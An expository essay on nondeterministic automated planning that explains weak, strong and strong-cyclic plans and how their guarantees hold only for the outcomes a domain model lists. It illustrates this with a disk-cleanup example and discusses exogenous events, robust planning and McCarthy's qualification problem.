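# Planning guarantees and the outcomes their models leave out

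## What does a strong plan promise?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a planner, works out in advance what an agent should do. The planner takes a description of the starting situation, the goal and the actions open to the agent, and returns a plan. A designer writes this description, called the domain model. In the simplest setting, every action has exactly one result, and a plan is an ordered list of actions. But many real actions can have different results. A gripper may drop an object, a network transfer may fail, and a customer at an online checkout may choose cash or a card. For such cases, the designer lists several possible results for an action, and the planner looks for a plan that handles all of them.

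When a planner finds a strong plan, it can also prove that the plan works. Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso (1998), in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, gave an automatic procedure for finding plans that are guaranteed to reach the goal "regardless of non-determinism", when automatic planning in such settings was still an open problem. This guarantee is appealing where mistakes have serious consequences, but it is easy to misread because it covers only the outcomes that the designer wrote down.

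### States, actions and policies

The standard setting is called fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning. "Fully observable" means that the agent can always see which state it is in. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026), a paper about a planner of that name, sets out the formal definitions. The designer chooses a finite set of facts, each of which can be true or false, and a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action has a precondition, a set of facts that must be true before the agent can take it, and a finite, non-empty list of effects. Each effect makes some facts true and others false. When the agent takes the action, exactly one effect occurs, and the agent cannot choose which. These effects are the action's listed outcomes.

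In this invented example, a software agent must free space on a full disk without losing a certain large file. Four facts are enough to describe the situation: *present* (the file is on the disk), *copied* (a remote copy exists), *free* (the disk has room) and *tried* (the agent has attempted a copy). At the start, only *present* is true. A goal state is any state in which *free* is true and the file still exists somewhere, meaning that *present* or *copied* is also true.

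| Action | Needs | Listed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | *present* | *copied* becomes true; or nothing happens to file or disk |
| Delete | *present* and *copied* | *free* becomes true and *present* becomes false |
| Compress | *present* | *free* becomes true |

Copy also makes *tried* true, whatever the outcome. This only records the attempt, but the example needs it. Otherwise, a copy that did nothing would leave the state unchanged, and a rule that looks only at the current state would have to give the same action again.

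Such a rule is a policy, which gives one action for each state it covers. In the textbook *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016), an agent follows a policy by observing the current state, taking the action given for that state, and repeating until it reaches a state the policy doesn't cover. A plan with branches ("if the copy worked, do this, otherwise that") can be written as a policy as long as the facts in the state distinguish the branches.

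A policy and a start state determine a set of executions. Each execution is a sequence of states and actions that can result from following the policy from the start state, when each action can have any of its listed outcomes. Everything a planner proves about the policy concerns only these executions.

### Weak, strong and strong-cyclic plans

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three grades of plan by how many of a plan's possible executions reach the goal, and its names for them are still used.

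A weak plan has at least one execution that reaches the goal. For example, the plan "copy; if copied, delete" can free the disk but isn't guaranteed to. In one execution, the copy succeeds and the agent deletes the local file, which frees the disk. In the other, the copy does nothing and the agent stops with the disk still full, because the plan has no instruction for that case.

A strong plan reaches the goal in every execution, within a bounded number of steps. "Copy; if copied then delete, else compress" is one, and the example is small enough to check by writing out every execution:

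- Start with {*present*}. Copy succeeds, giving {*present*, *tried*, *copied*}. Delete then gives {*tried*, *copied*, *free*}.
- Start with {*present*}. Copy does nothing, giving {*present*, *tried*}. Compress then gives {*present*, *tried*, *free*}.

These are the only two executions, since copy has two listed outcomes and the remaining actions have one each. Both end in a goal state after two actions. The file survives remotely in the first and in compressed form on the disk in the second.

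(Compress on its own is also a strong plan, and a shorter one. A designer might still prefer the longer plan, because removing a file usually frees more space than shrinking it, but the goal as written does not distinguish between the two.)

Under the plan "copy until copied, then delete", copy may succeed on the first attempt, the second, or any later one. It may also do nothing every time, and that one infinite execution is enough to disqualify the plan as strong. The plan is still strong-cyclic, because from every state the agent can reach under it, some continuation leads to the goal. Cimatti and colleagues describe the executions of strong-cyclic plans as always having a possibility of terminating, and as having achieved the goal when they do terminate.

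We need a further assumption, called fairness, to conclude that a plan which always has a possibility of success will succeed. Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)*, give the usual version, that if the agent takes an action infinitely often in the same state, then every one of its listed outcomes occurs infinitely often. Fairness rules out an endless run of failed copies, but it puts no limit on how long the agent must wait. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) points out that when actions have costs, a loop that the agent can enter yields finite executions of arbitrarily high cost, even though success is guaranteed. If every attempt to copy the file takes an hour of network time, no number of hours is certain to be enough.

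*Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes a strong plan as a winning strategy in a game against an adversary, and a strong-cyclic plan as a winning strategy against nature. An adversary who picks the outcomes can defeat the retrying agent by picking "nothing happens" every time. In the game against nature, outcomes aren't picked to defeat the agent, so the copy eventually succeeds. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) makes the same distinction by labelling the actions themselves adversarial or fair, and the labels determine which executions count as possible.

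The strong-cyclic guarantee can fail even when every step has an outcome that the domain model lists. Suppose someone has switched off the remote server for good. Each attempted copy then has a listed outcome ("nothing happens"), but the agent never finishes. The strong plan for the same task avoids this problem because it tries the copy once and then compresses.

Ghallab and colleagues call strong-cyclic plans "safe solutions" and strong plans "acyclic safe solutions". "Safe" here means that the goal stays within reach. A safe plan can still cause harm unless the designer has written a goal that excludes that harm, as in the disk example, where the goal requires that the file still exist.

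### Building a strong plan from the goal backwards

Enumerating executions works for a toy. For anything larger, planners can build the strong plan from the other end, by a construction that Aminof and colleagues trace to the 2003 paper. It goes like this:

1. Begin with the set of all goal states. Call it T₀.
2. Add every state in which the agent can take some action *all* of whose listed outcomes lie in the set already. Record that action for that state. The enlarged set is T₁.
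3. Repeat, to get T₂, T₃ and so on, until the set contains the start state or a round adds nothing new.

If the start state is added to the set, the recorded actions are a strong plan. If a round adds no new states and the start state is still outside the set, no strong plan exists in that domain model.

Ghallab and colleagues give a harbour example in which a container must get from a ship to either of two gates. Parking it may put it in one of two parking areas or, if both are full, in a waiting area. Delivering it from a parking area may end at a gate or in a transit area short of the gates. The first round adds the two transit areas from which one more move always ends at a gate. The second adds both parking areas, since every listed outcome of delivering from there is either a gate or one of those transit areas. The third round adds the waiting area, the fourth the quayside and the fifth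 the ship. The container therefore reaches a gate in at most five actions. If the goal is one particular gate, no strong plan exists, because a delivery can always end at the wrong gate. The best available option is then a strong-cyclic plan of sending the container back and trying again.

In the disk example, compress has a single outcome, which is a goal state, so the construction adds the start state in the first round and the planner returns "compress". If we remove compress from the model, the first round adds the states in which the file is both present and copied, because delete leads from them to the goal. In the second round, copy cannot add the start state, because one of its outcomes is in the set but the other, {*present*, *tried*}, is not. Nothing is added, so the construction stops. This proves that no strong plan exists without compress, and that an agent with only copy and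 delete has to rely on retrying.

Even when no strong plan exists, there is always a "best-effort" policy the agent can follow. A policy is best-effort if no other policy does at least as well for every way the outcomes might turn out and strictly better for some. Aminof and colleagues built their planner to produce these policies too. When a strong plan exists, the best-effort policies are exactly the strong ones.

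Strong plans are hard to find in practice because there are so many states. Thirty yes-or-no facts already give more than a billion, and finding strong plans is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take time exponential in the size of the description. Where they can, planners reduce the work by handling whole sets of states at once. MBP, the planner that Cimatti and colleagues built, represents a set of states by a logical formula, and a short formula can stand for an enormous set. In FONDANT's formalism, a plan that works from one state also works from any state in which the same facts and more are true, so the planner needs to store only the smallest states. On 222 test problems of the kind that leading strong planners use, FONDANT solved at least as many as those planners did in every domain. These techniques speed up the search through the domain model, but they don't check whether the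 model is right.

### The guarantee as a conditional

Aminof and colleagues define an "environment" as a function that takes everything that has happened so far, including the action the agent has just taken, and returns one effect from that action's list. A policy is strong if it reaches the goal against every such function, including those that depend on all of the agent's earlier moves and always return the worst effect available. A remote copy that arrives with half its contents missing is not on the list, so no environment under this definition can produce it.

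Written out in full, then, the guarantee for the disk plan is a conditional:

> If the file is on the disk at the start, the agent observes the state correctly before each action, and each action it takes has one of its listed results, then after at most two actions the disk has room and the file still exists.

The general form replaces the details with "the start state is as described" in the "if" part and "the goal is reached within *n* steps" in the "then" part. The promise of a strong-cyclic plan also assumes fairness, and it sets no bound on the number of steps.

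The proof uses each of these conditions. Suppose that the world is in a state that entered the backward construction in round *i*, and that the agent knows which state it is. The condition on the start state makes this true at the beginning. The policy gives the action recorded for that state, and all of that action's listed outcomes entered in earlier rounds. Because the real result is a listed one, the world is now in a state from an earlier round. Because the agent observes that state correctly, it takes the action recorded for it. The round number therefore drops with every action, and when it reaches zero the world is in a goal state. Without correct observation, the agent might mistake a failed copy for a successful one and delete the only version of the file.

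The proof cannot establish that its own conditions hold. A copy command might behave just as the table describes on one machine, but occasionally leave a truncated file under the right name on another. When that happens, the agent checks, finds a file there, and records *copied* as true. A designer who does not know about the fault writes the same domain model for both machines, so the planner returns the same plan with the same valid proof, even though the agent can still lose the file on the second machine. Since the proof is identical in the two cases, it cannot be evidence about which machine one has.

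A plan is easier to prove strong when the model lists fewer outcomes. If we remove "nothing happens" from the outcomes of copy, the weak plan "copy; if copied, delete" has only one execution left. That execution reaches the goal, so the plan is now strong, even though the machine hasn't changed. Ciolek and colleagues order domain models by the assumptions they make. A model that makes more assumptions, for instance by listing fewer outcomes, allows fewer executions. A plan that is strong over the larger set of executions is also strong over the smaller one, but the reverse does not hold. We therefore learn rather little from hearing that a plan is strong unless we also know how many outcomes the model lists for each action.

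The conditional is still useful because it reduces an open-ended worry about the plan to a definite set of claims about the world. For the disk plan, these claims cover only the two outcomes of copy, the single outcomes of delete and compress, the initial state of the disk, and the reliability of the agent's check. The claims concern only the actions that the policy takes in the states it reaches, so a mistake in the description of an action it never uses does not affect the guarantee. Listing an outcome that never occurs does not affect it either, although too many such outcomes may leave the planner with no strong plan to find. If one of the claims is false, the plan may still succeed, but the proof does not cover that case.

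The people who build these planners acknowledge that their models leave out some outcomes. Ciolek and colleagues begin their paper by saying that no planning domain is ever complete. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of throwing a die, which has a short, clear list of outcomes, and point out that the die may still roll off the board and end up under the table.

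## What can a list of outcomes leave out?

The die under the table is a missing outcome. Designers also leave out conditions that an action needs, changes that other people make, and facts that matter to the goal, and they can describe the starting situation wrongly. These errors do different kinds of damage. The plan for the full disk, "copy; if copied then delete, else compress", can illustrate them. It comes with a proof that after at most two actions the disk has room and the file still exists.

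### Five gaps in the disk model

Suppose first that the copy command actually moves the file, deleting the original from the disk during the transfer. If the transfer succeeds, the file is on the server and the disk has room, so the agent reaches the goal a step early by a route that isn't in the model. If the connection drops after the original is deleted, the state is {*tried*, *free*} and no action can restore the file. This is a dead end, a state from which no plan can reach the goal. Ciolek and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot can walk or run down a corridor. Running is more efficient in a model where it always succeeds, but if running can also break the robot, that missing outcome makes every goal unreachable if it occurs.

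Deleting may require conditions that the model doesn't list. If another program has locked the file, delete does nothing and the state stays {*present*, *tried*, *copied*}. The policy gives delete for that state, so the agent keeps trying for as long as the lock lasts. Sometimes the model already has a fact for the missing condition. For example, some compression programs write the compressed file before they remove the original, so compress may need *free*, which is false when the disk is full.

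An exogenous event is a change in the world that the agent did not cause. Suppose a colleague edits the file after the agent has copied it. The agent then deletes the edited version, and only the older copy remains on the server.

A truncated copy causes similar damage. The model has a single fact, *copied*, but should have separate facts for whether a file with the right name is on the server and whether its contents are complete.

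Finally, last month's version of the file may already be on the server when the agent starts, although the designer wrote that *copied* is false. The agent tries to copy the file and nothing happens. It then looks for a file with the right name, finds the old one, and deletes the only current version.

| What the model lacks | Goal | File | Do the four facts show the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome (copying removes the original, then the transfer fails) | Missed | Lost | Yes, but too late: *present* is false after a copy |
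| A precondition (the file is locked) | Missed while the lock lasts | Safe | Yes: *free* is still false after delete |
| An exogenous event (a colleague edits the file) | Met as written | Edits lost | No |
| A state variable (the copy is truncated) | Appears met | Lost | No |
| The true start state (an old version is on the server) | Appears met | Current version lost | Only before the first action, when *copied* is already true |

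In the last three cases the agent finishes in {*tried*, *copied*, *free*}, the same state as after a perfect run, so it has no reason to suspect anything. The lock does the least harm and is easy to notice. Whether the agent can notice a problem depends on whether it affects a fact in the model, not on whether it is an event or a missing precondition. If the colleague had removed the file instead of editing it, for example, *present* would have turned false and the agent could have seen it.

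The same gap can also fall under more than one heading. A designer could handle the lock by adding a precondition to delete, which requires adding a new fact to the model, or by adding "nothing happens" to delete's outcomes. *Planning with External Events* (Blythe, 1994) sorts uncertainty into uncertain effects, uncertain starting conditions and external events, but warns that the classes overlap. For example, an earlier planner, Cassandra, represented an uncertain effect as one that depends on an unknown starting condition. A single failure may also need several repairs. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), a robot's first model leads to a plan that spills water, and the robot improves the model by learning new state variables and new causal processes, including some that run without the robot doing anything.

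### Which gaps break which guarantee

If a model lists every real outcome, any strong plan the planner finds will still work even if the model also lists impossible outcomes, because the planner checked every real execution.

Bonet, De Giacomo and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Planning*, prove a more general version. They merge a family of problems into one model, in which each action has every outcome it has in any member. A policy that reaches the goal in every execution of the merged model also reaches it in each member, even if many of the listed outcomes are impossible in that member.

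The proof requires that the agent can tell from its observations whether the goal holds and which actions are available. In the disk example, the agent may be unable to tell either. An intact copy looks the same to the agent as a truncated one, but the designer wants only an intact copy. A locked file also looks the same as an unlocked one, but delete works only on unlocked files. A complete list of outcomes is therefore not enough if the facts used to describe them leave out these differences.

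A strong-cyclic plan can fail even with suitable facts and every real outcome listed. It may rely on a listed outcome that never occurs, for example because someone has switched off the remote server.

Bonet and colleagues give a subtler example. A counter starts above zero, and the agent can see only whether it is at zero. An action called Dec should lower it by one, so Dec has two listed outcomes, "still above zero" and "zero". "Repeat Dec until zero" is a strong-cyclic plan, and it works on any ordinary counter. But it can fail on a counter where Dec *raises* the value whenever it is at 5. Starting from 7, the value goes to 6, then 5, then alternates between 6 and 5 for ever. Every step has the listed outcome "still above zero", but the counter never reaches zero.

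This can happen even when the action isn't faulty. *Learning Features and Abstract Actions for Computing Generalized Plans* (2018) explains that a number decreased infinitely often is guaranteed to reach zero only if it is increased finitely many times. An agent that repeatedly deletes a temporary file and then writes a new log file to the same folder may never empty the folder, even though "the folder is now empty" is a reasonable outcome to list for deleting a file.

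Robots have had this problem since at least the early 1970s, when PLANEX carried out plans on the robot Shakey (Fritz, 2005, *Execution Monitoring*). PLANEX repeated parts of a plan that had failed to achieve their intended effects, so it could loop forever if the designer had listed an effect that the action doesn't have.

The retrying agent still keeps part of its guarantee. If the list contains every real outcome, the agent never enters a state that its policy doesn't cover, and it stops only at a goal, so it can fail only by running forever. "Copy until copied, then delete" may leave the disk full, but it doesn't lose the file, because the file exists in every state the plan can reach.

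A missing outcome can break both guarantees, because the real execution may be one that the planner never checked. Which guarantees fail depends on the state the outcome leads to. After a failed deletion, the policy still specifies an action, so if the lock is temporary, the agent reaches the goal late and only the bound on the number of steps fails. A missing precondition has much the same effect here, because the action has a result that isn't on its list. A false start state also takes the agent outside the checked executions, unless the policy happens to work from the true start state.

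If the missing outcome leads to a dead end, retrying raises the chance of reaching it. Suppose that each attempt to copy succeeds with probability *q*, destroys the file with probability *p*, and otherwise does nothing, independently of earlier attempts. The strong plan tries once, so it loses the file in this way with probability *p*. The retrying plan continues until an attempt succeeds or destroys the file, so it loses the file with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*). If *p* is 0.001 and *q* is 0.01, the strong plan loses the file once in 1,000 runs, and the retrying plan once in 11.

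### Adding events to the model

Exogenous events are awkward to list because they can happen whatever the agent is doing. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) distinguishes two ways of modelling them, using the example of an office robot that collects mail. In an implicit-event model, the designer includes the event in the outcomes of each action. Moving to the next room has outcomes such as "moved, no new mail" and "moved, and mail has arrived". In an explicit-event model, the designer describes the arrival of mail once, with its own effects and probability, and adds a rule for combining it with the robot's actions.

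Folding events into actions suits planners that accept only actions, but the lists quickly grow long. If each of *n* independent events may or may not occur after an action, the events can combine in 2ⁿ ways. A complete list must pair each combination with each of the action's own results. The two outcomes of copy become as many as 2,048 with ten events, and more than two million with twenty. The designer also has to extend the list of every other action, including waiting.

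Describing events separately keeps the description short but makes it harder to specify how their effects combine. If mail arrives while the robot is emptying the mailbox, the robot gets the new mail only if it arrives before the robot finishes. Sometimes no ordering of the events gives the right result. Lifting either side of a table alone spills a glass of water on it, but lifting both sides together doesn't. Boutilier and colleagues therefore discuss simplifying assumptions, for instance that the agent's action always comes first and that the order of the events makes no difference.

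Such assumptions can bring back a problem that the designer thought was solved. To handle the edited file, we can add a fact *current*, meaning that the remote copy matches the file on the disk. A successful copy makes it true, an edit makes it false, and delete now requires it. If the agent sees that the copy is out of date, it compresses the file instead. But suppose the combining rule allows events only after an action and before the agent next looks at the disk. The model then includes edits but omits any that fall between the look and the deletion, although a real file can be edited then.

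Blythe's planner avoids the huge lists by ignoring events until one threatens the plan. Each event has preconditions and a fixed probability. An unprotected package at an airport, for example, disappears with probability 0.1 in each hour. In the worked example, the agent has to send a package from the Pittsburgh post office to the Seattle post office. The planner first writes a plan as though no events existed: taxi, plane, taxi. A second routine then searches for events that could defeat the plan, and finds two:

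- The plan needs the Seattle taxi to drive from the post office to the airport, but by then it may already have gone there. The taxi changes places with probability 0.2 in each of the six hours beforehand, so the chance that it has moved an odd number of times is (1 − 0.6⁶)/2, or about 0.477.
- The package may disappear from Seattle airport during the hour that the taxi takes to arrive. The probability is 0.1.

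The planner can prevent the event, shorten the time in which it can occur, or add a branch to deal with its consequences. For the taxi, it adds a branch that skips the drive if the taxi is already at the airport. Nothing can recover a lost package, so the planner protects the package by adding steps to store it in a locker.

This process ends when the estimated probability of success passes a threshold, so it doesn't prove that the plan works. Blythe's program also looks for only some of the sequences of events that could defeat a plan. Finding all of them is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in all cases. The program also allows events only during actions that take time. Loading a taxi takes no time in the model, so nothing can go wrong during loading.

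### Planning between safe states

A high probability of success may not be good enough when an event can destroy the agent. In *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020) tested a more cautious approach in two simulated settings. In one, an underwater vehicle collects samples in an area that ships cross, and a ship that moves onto the vehicle destroys it. In the other, an agent crosses platforms that shrink and disappear.

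The agent and its environment take turns. After each action, any set of applicable, independent events may occur. Events are independent if none removes a fact that another needs or produces. Chrpa and colleagues call a state safe if no sequence of events alone can turn it into a dead end. The vehicle is safe away from the shipping lanes but may have to cross one to reach a sample.

The method first looks for a plan with few unsafe actions in a row. Before the agent starts a stretch of that plan, the planner checks that the stretch will end in a safe state whatever the ships do. It tracks the facts that events might have made false and accepts an action only if none of the action's preconditions is among them. In one problem, a ship needs eight steps to interfere with the vehicle's path and the vehicle needs five to cross, so the planner accepts the crossing. If the next stretch fails the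 check, the planner looks for another route to the next safe state, and if there isn't one, the agent waits.

Chrpa and colleagues ran this method 100 times on each of 12 problems, and it succeeded every time. They also tried the common approach of ignoring events and planning again whenever the next action turns out to be impossible. That approach succeeded in 49 to 98 of 100 runs on the ship problems and in 1 to 24 on the platform problems. When they rewrote the events as action outcomes and gave the problems to PRP, a leading FOND planner, it solved one of the 12 in 987 seconds and none of the others within 1,800 seconds.

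The perfect score requires someone to tell the planner which states are safe, and the agent may wait in one forever. It can't cross three shrinking platforms in a row, for instance, although a strong-cyclic plan for doing so exists. The guarantee also covers only the events in the model. In the model, ships keep to their own lanes, so a ship that left its lane could destroy the vehicle in a supposedly safe state.

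*On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2024) later relaxed the rule about turns. It allows any finite sequence of events between two actions, because actions and events may take different amounts of time. A robust plan is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal whichever events occur, so the agent doesn't need to observe them.

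Chrpa and Karpas check such a plan by searching for a sequence of events that would block one of its actions or prevent it from reaching its goal. If no such sequence exists, the plan is robust. Suppose that copying always succeeds in the disk example. "Copy, then delete" still isn't robust, because an edit can make *current* false just before the deletion. "Compress" is robust, because it needs only *present*, which an edit doesn't change.

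The exact check can take exponential time, so Chrpa and Karpas also offer a faster one, which assumes that events can make new facts true but never make old ones false. Under this assumption, a ship with little fuel can sail indefinitely, because using fuel never makes it false that the ship has some. The list again includes outcomes that can't happen, so the fast check rejects some robust plans, but any plan that passes is robust.

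Two years later, Chrpa and Karpas (2026), in *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature*, gave methods that work out exactly which variables events can change. They tested these methods on 12 problems in which ships had limited fuel or dogs were on leashes of fixed length. The fast method wrongly reported that nine of the solvable problems had no robust plan, while the exact methods found one for each. On the last leash problem, the exact methods took about three minutes and the fast method took a quarter of a second.

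Robust plans are demanding because the agent can't wait for a better moment. In *On Verifying Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature* (2024), Chrpa and Karpas let each action in a fixed sequence wait for a condition, such as a clear shipping lane. Their method for generating these strategies, in *On Generating Robust Plans and Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature* (2025), assumes that events occur randomly but fairly. Under that assumption the lane eventually clears, but if a ship actually anchors there permanently, a vehicle following the strategy waits forever.

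## Why can the list not simply be completed?

The designer can add the lock, the colleague's edit and the truncated copy to the disk model so that the planner takes them into account, but someone can always think of another way for the plan to go wrong. Nobody can list all the conditions that an action needs in order to work as intended, a difficulty that the computer scientist McCarthy (1977) called the qualification problem in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*.

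McCarthy's example is crossing a river by boat. A simple rule might be that if things get into a boat at one point on the shore, the boat moves to another point, and they get out, then they are at the second point. The rule is false for a rowing boat that has a leak or no oars. The designer can add those exceptions, but then a critic points out that a diesel boat may stop if a passing hawk drops a cow turd on its exhaust stack.

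Three years later, in *Circumscription*, McCarthy added that the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and must fit each other. The list is still incomplete, and each new condition makes the rule harder to use, because the agent has to establish all of them before it can conclude that the boat will get across.

Even a complete list would not solve the problem, because the agent couldn't check everything on it. *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) illustrates this with a car. A potato in the tail pipe stops the engine from starting, but drivers don't look for one. If a driver did look, someone could still put a potato in the pipe while the driver walked to the front door and sat down.

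### Assuming that nothing interferes

McCarthy's answer was to give the rule an open-ended exception. A boat can cross the river "unless something prevents it", and the agent assumes by default that nothing does. In circumscription, his formal version of this assumption, the agent conjectures that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If those facts don't imply a leak, a missing oar or any other obstacle, the agent concludes that the boat can cross. If it later learns of a leak, it withdraws the conclusion.

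Ordinary logic doesn't allow such withdrawals, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. The proof that a plan is strong uses ordinary logic, so it stays valid when we learn that the file is locked. The discovery instead refutes the designer's assumption, made before the planner started, that the domain model left out nothing relevant.

McCarthy explains the difference with a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A solver might suggest walking half a mile upstream to a bridge or, when told there isn't one, using a helicopter. He might also object to the intended solution because a sea monster could swallow the boat. We can dismiss all this in a puzzle because, by convention, nothing exists beyond what the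 text and common knowledge imply. At a real river, the absence of a bridge is only a hypothesis. McCarthy concludes that circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in puzzles and a rule of conjecture in life. A planner treats every domain model as a puzzle, assuming that nothing exists beyond what the model implies.

McCarthy thinks that assigning sea monsters a low probability doesn't solve the problem. People settle on the normal reading of the situation before they think of sea monsters, so the monsters aren't among the possibilities they assign probabilities to. Blythe's planner for packages has the same limitation. It can allow for a package disappearing from the airport only because someone wrote that event, with its probability, into the model.

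### Blaming the wrong event

To use default assumptions, an agent needs an exact rule for which abnormalities to assume away. An obvious rule is to compare every story that fits the known facts and discard any that has all the abnormalities of another story plus at least one more. The remaining stories are called minimal, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of them.

Thielscher shows that this rule fails on a story with just two actions. An agent puts a potato in the tail pipe and then tries to start the engine. Each action works unless something abnormal prevents it; the potato might be too heavy to lift, for instance. We would expect the potato to go in and the engine not to start. But there are two minimal stories:

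- The potato goes in, and the engine doesn't start. The only abnormality is in starting the engine.
- The potato unaccountably doesn't go in, and the engine starts. The only abnormality is in inserting the potato.

Neither story's abnormalities are a subset of the other's, so the rule keeps both. The agent therefore can't conclude that the potato goes in, or that the engine won't start. Thielscher's later paper *The Qualification Problem* credits Vladimir Lifschitz with finding this defect in 1987, and gives a version in which a robot glues a block to a table and then tries to move it. There, every action is impossible in at least one minimal story, so a robot that followed the rule couldn't plan anything.

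In the second story, the wrong action fails. The potato would cause the engine to fail, but nothing would cause the insertion of the potato to fail. Thielscher fixes this by giving each action a fact that means "this action is disqualified" and treating it like any other fact about the world. The fact is false at the start by default and keeps its value until something changes it. An action can make it true. For example, inserting the potato clogs the pipe, and the clogged pipe disqualifies starting the engine.

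The agent now counts abnormalities only in the starting state. It rejects the second story because that story has to begin with an abnormality, such as a potato that is too heavy, while the first begins with none. The engine's disqualification in the first story doesn't count because it happens later, as a normal consequence of what the agent did.

The same facts let an agent reason backwards from a failure to possible causes. But sometimes no listed cause fits. Suppose the engine fails to start, the agent waits, and the engine then starts. Waiting has no effects, so any cause in the model would have persisted. Thielscher calls such a failure "miraculous" and lets the agent record that it happened without giving a reason. He included this category because an agent may rule out every cause it can imagine and still find that the action fails.

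Default assumptions need care when an action has several listed outcomes. Thielscher imagines a neighbourhood where someone puts potatoes in tail pipes, so waiting has two possible outcomes: either nothing happens or a potato ends up in the pipe. An older method assumes that no abnormality has occurred unless the agent can prove it, starting with the earliest. It predicts that the car will start after the wait, because the agent can't prove that there is a potato in the pipe. Thielscher's method makes assumptions only about the starting state, so both outcomes remain possible and the agent doesn't assume that the car will start.

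An agent that reasons this way can assume something won't happen only if the designer hasn't listed it as a possible outcome. If the designer adds the potato to the outcomes of waiting, the agent has to plan for it.

### Actions that can't run and actions that go wrong

Martin and Thielscher, in *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, built these ideas into FLUX, a programming language for agents. They distinguish two ways an action can go wrong. Sometimes the agent can't carry it out, for instance because the robot's gripper is broken. The designer puts such obstacles among the action's preconditions. In other cases the agent carries out the action but gets an unexpected result, as when a slippery block falls out of the gripper. The designer includes these results in the description of the action's effects. In the disk example, a lock on the file belongs with the preconditions and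 a truncated copy with the effects.

A FLUX agent plans as though every action will work normally. If one fails, the agent drops a default assumption to explain the failure and plans again. The designer still has to specify what happens when an action fails. In the FLUX model, a slippery block always lands on the table, so the model doesn't cover a block that breaks on landing.

Kvarnström and Doherty (2000), in *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints*, proposed an alternative in which each action has an enabling fact that is true by default at every moment, not just at the start. In their main example, three men try to board a plane. One, Boris, has a gun in his pocket, which makes the enabling fact for boarding false. If he got rid of the gun, the fact would automatically become true again. In Thielscher's scheme, a disqualification persists, so the designer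 must also describe what removes it. Another man, Dimiter, is drunk, and the airline may or may not let him on. In his case, they suspend the default without replacing it, so the fact may be true or false.

They therefore distinguish an action that is sure to fail from one that may fail. (Both pairs of researchers call their two kinds "strong" and "weak", but they define the words differently, and neither meaning is related to strong plans.) The method is convenient, but it is meant for predicting what will happen and doesn't fully handle working out why an action failed. Kvarnström and Doherty also assume, for the plane example, that the designer knows every reason why boarding might fail.

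They are also unusually explicit about what a failed action does to the world. It may do nothing, have effects that the designer knows, have unknown effects while it runs, or set off an unknown chain of events that continues afterwards. Their solution covers the first two. To cover the other two in a FOND model, a designer would have to list a great many outcomes.

### Adding outcomes until no plan is left

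The disk model shows what happens to the guarantee as the list grows. At first, "copy; if copied then delete, else compress" is a strong plan, and so is "compress" alone. Now the designer adds three outcomes, each of which could happen on a real machine:

1. Copy may remove the original and then fail, which loses the file. No strong plan can now begin with copy, so the planner returns "compress".
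2. Compress may do nothing, because the disk is too full to hold the compressed version. There is no longer any strong plan, although "compress until the disk has room" is strong-cyclic.
3. Compress may destroy the file. Copy and compress are the only actions available at the start, and both can now lead to a dead end, so there is no strong-cyclic plan either.

Each added outcome makes the model more accurate, but after the third the planner can't guarantee anything. The agent can still follow a best-effort policy, but it may lose the file.

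The disk model has four yes-or-no facts, which give sixteen possible states. At the extreme, the designer could list all sixteen as possible outcomes of every action. This would complete the list in one sense, because it would include every result an action could have on those four facts.

No strong plan then exists from any state that isn't already a goal. Every action can now lead to a state outside the set of goal states, so the first round of the backward construction adds no states. Each action can also return the agent to its previous state, and this can happen every time, so no plan is guaranteed to reach the goal within a fixed number of steps. This holds for any number of states.

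A strong-cyclic plan doesn't need a fixed number of steps, but it must never enter a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable. An agent that isn't at the goal has to take at least one action, and that action may lead anywhere. If the model contains even one dead end, then, no strong-cyclic plan exists. In the disk model, the state in which the file is on neither the disk nor the server is a dead end, because the agent can't copy, delete or compress anything.

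If there are no dead ends, the result is just as useless, but for the opposite reason. The agent can then act in every state short of the goal. Any action it takes may lead straight to the goal, and fairness implies that one eventually will. Every policy that keeps acting therefore counts as strong-cyclic, however poor its choices, because its guarantee depends on an outcome that the designer added out of caution.

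A useful guarantee therefore has to exclude something. The designer can rule out particular outcomes, or allow them but limit how often they occur in one run. Even the list of all sixteen states excludes a good deal, such as the difference between a truncated copy and an intact one, which none of the four facts captures.

### Covering only what matters to the goal

A designer might reply that a model doesn't have to be complete. It has to include only what could affect whether the plan reaches its goal, so a model of crossing a river can leave out the colour of the boat.

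This is a better reply than it may seem, because McCarthy's endless list is a list of causes, and many causes can have the same outcome. A loose cable, a full server and an expired password all prevent the copy and leave the file where it was. The single outcome "nothing happens to file or disk" covers all three and any similar cause that nobody has thought of. If compress works as described, the plan that tries copying once and then compresses will succeed whichever cause occurs. Thielscher similarly uses one general fact, that a block is not movable, instead of trying to list every reason why it might not move.

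A false model can still serve its purpose. Kvarnström and Doherty discuss an example in which an emperor allows at most one yellow block, and the designer enforces this by declaring it impossible for a robot to paint a second one yellow. The robot could physically do it, but the planner never includes the forbidden action in a plan, which is all the emperor wants. The model would mislead only someone who used it to predict what would happen if the robot painted the block anyway.

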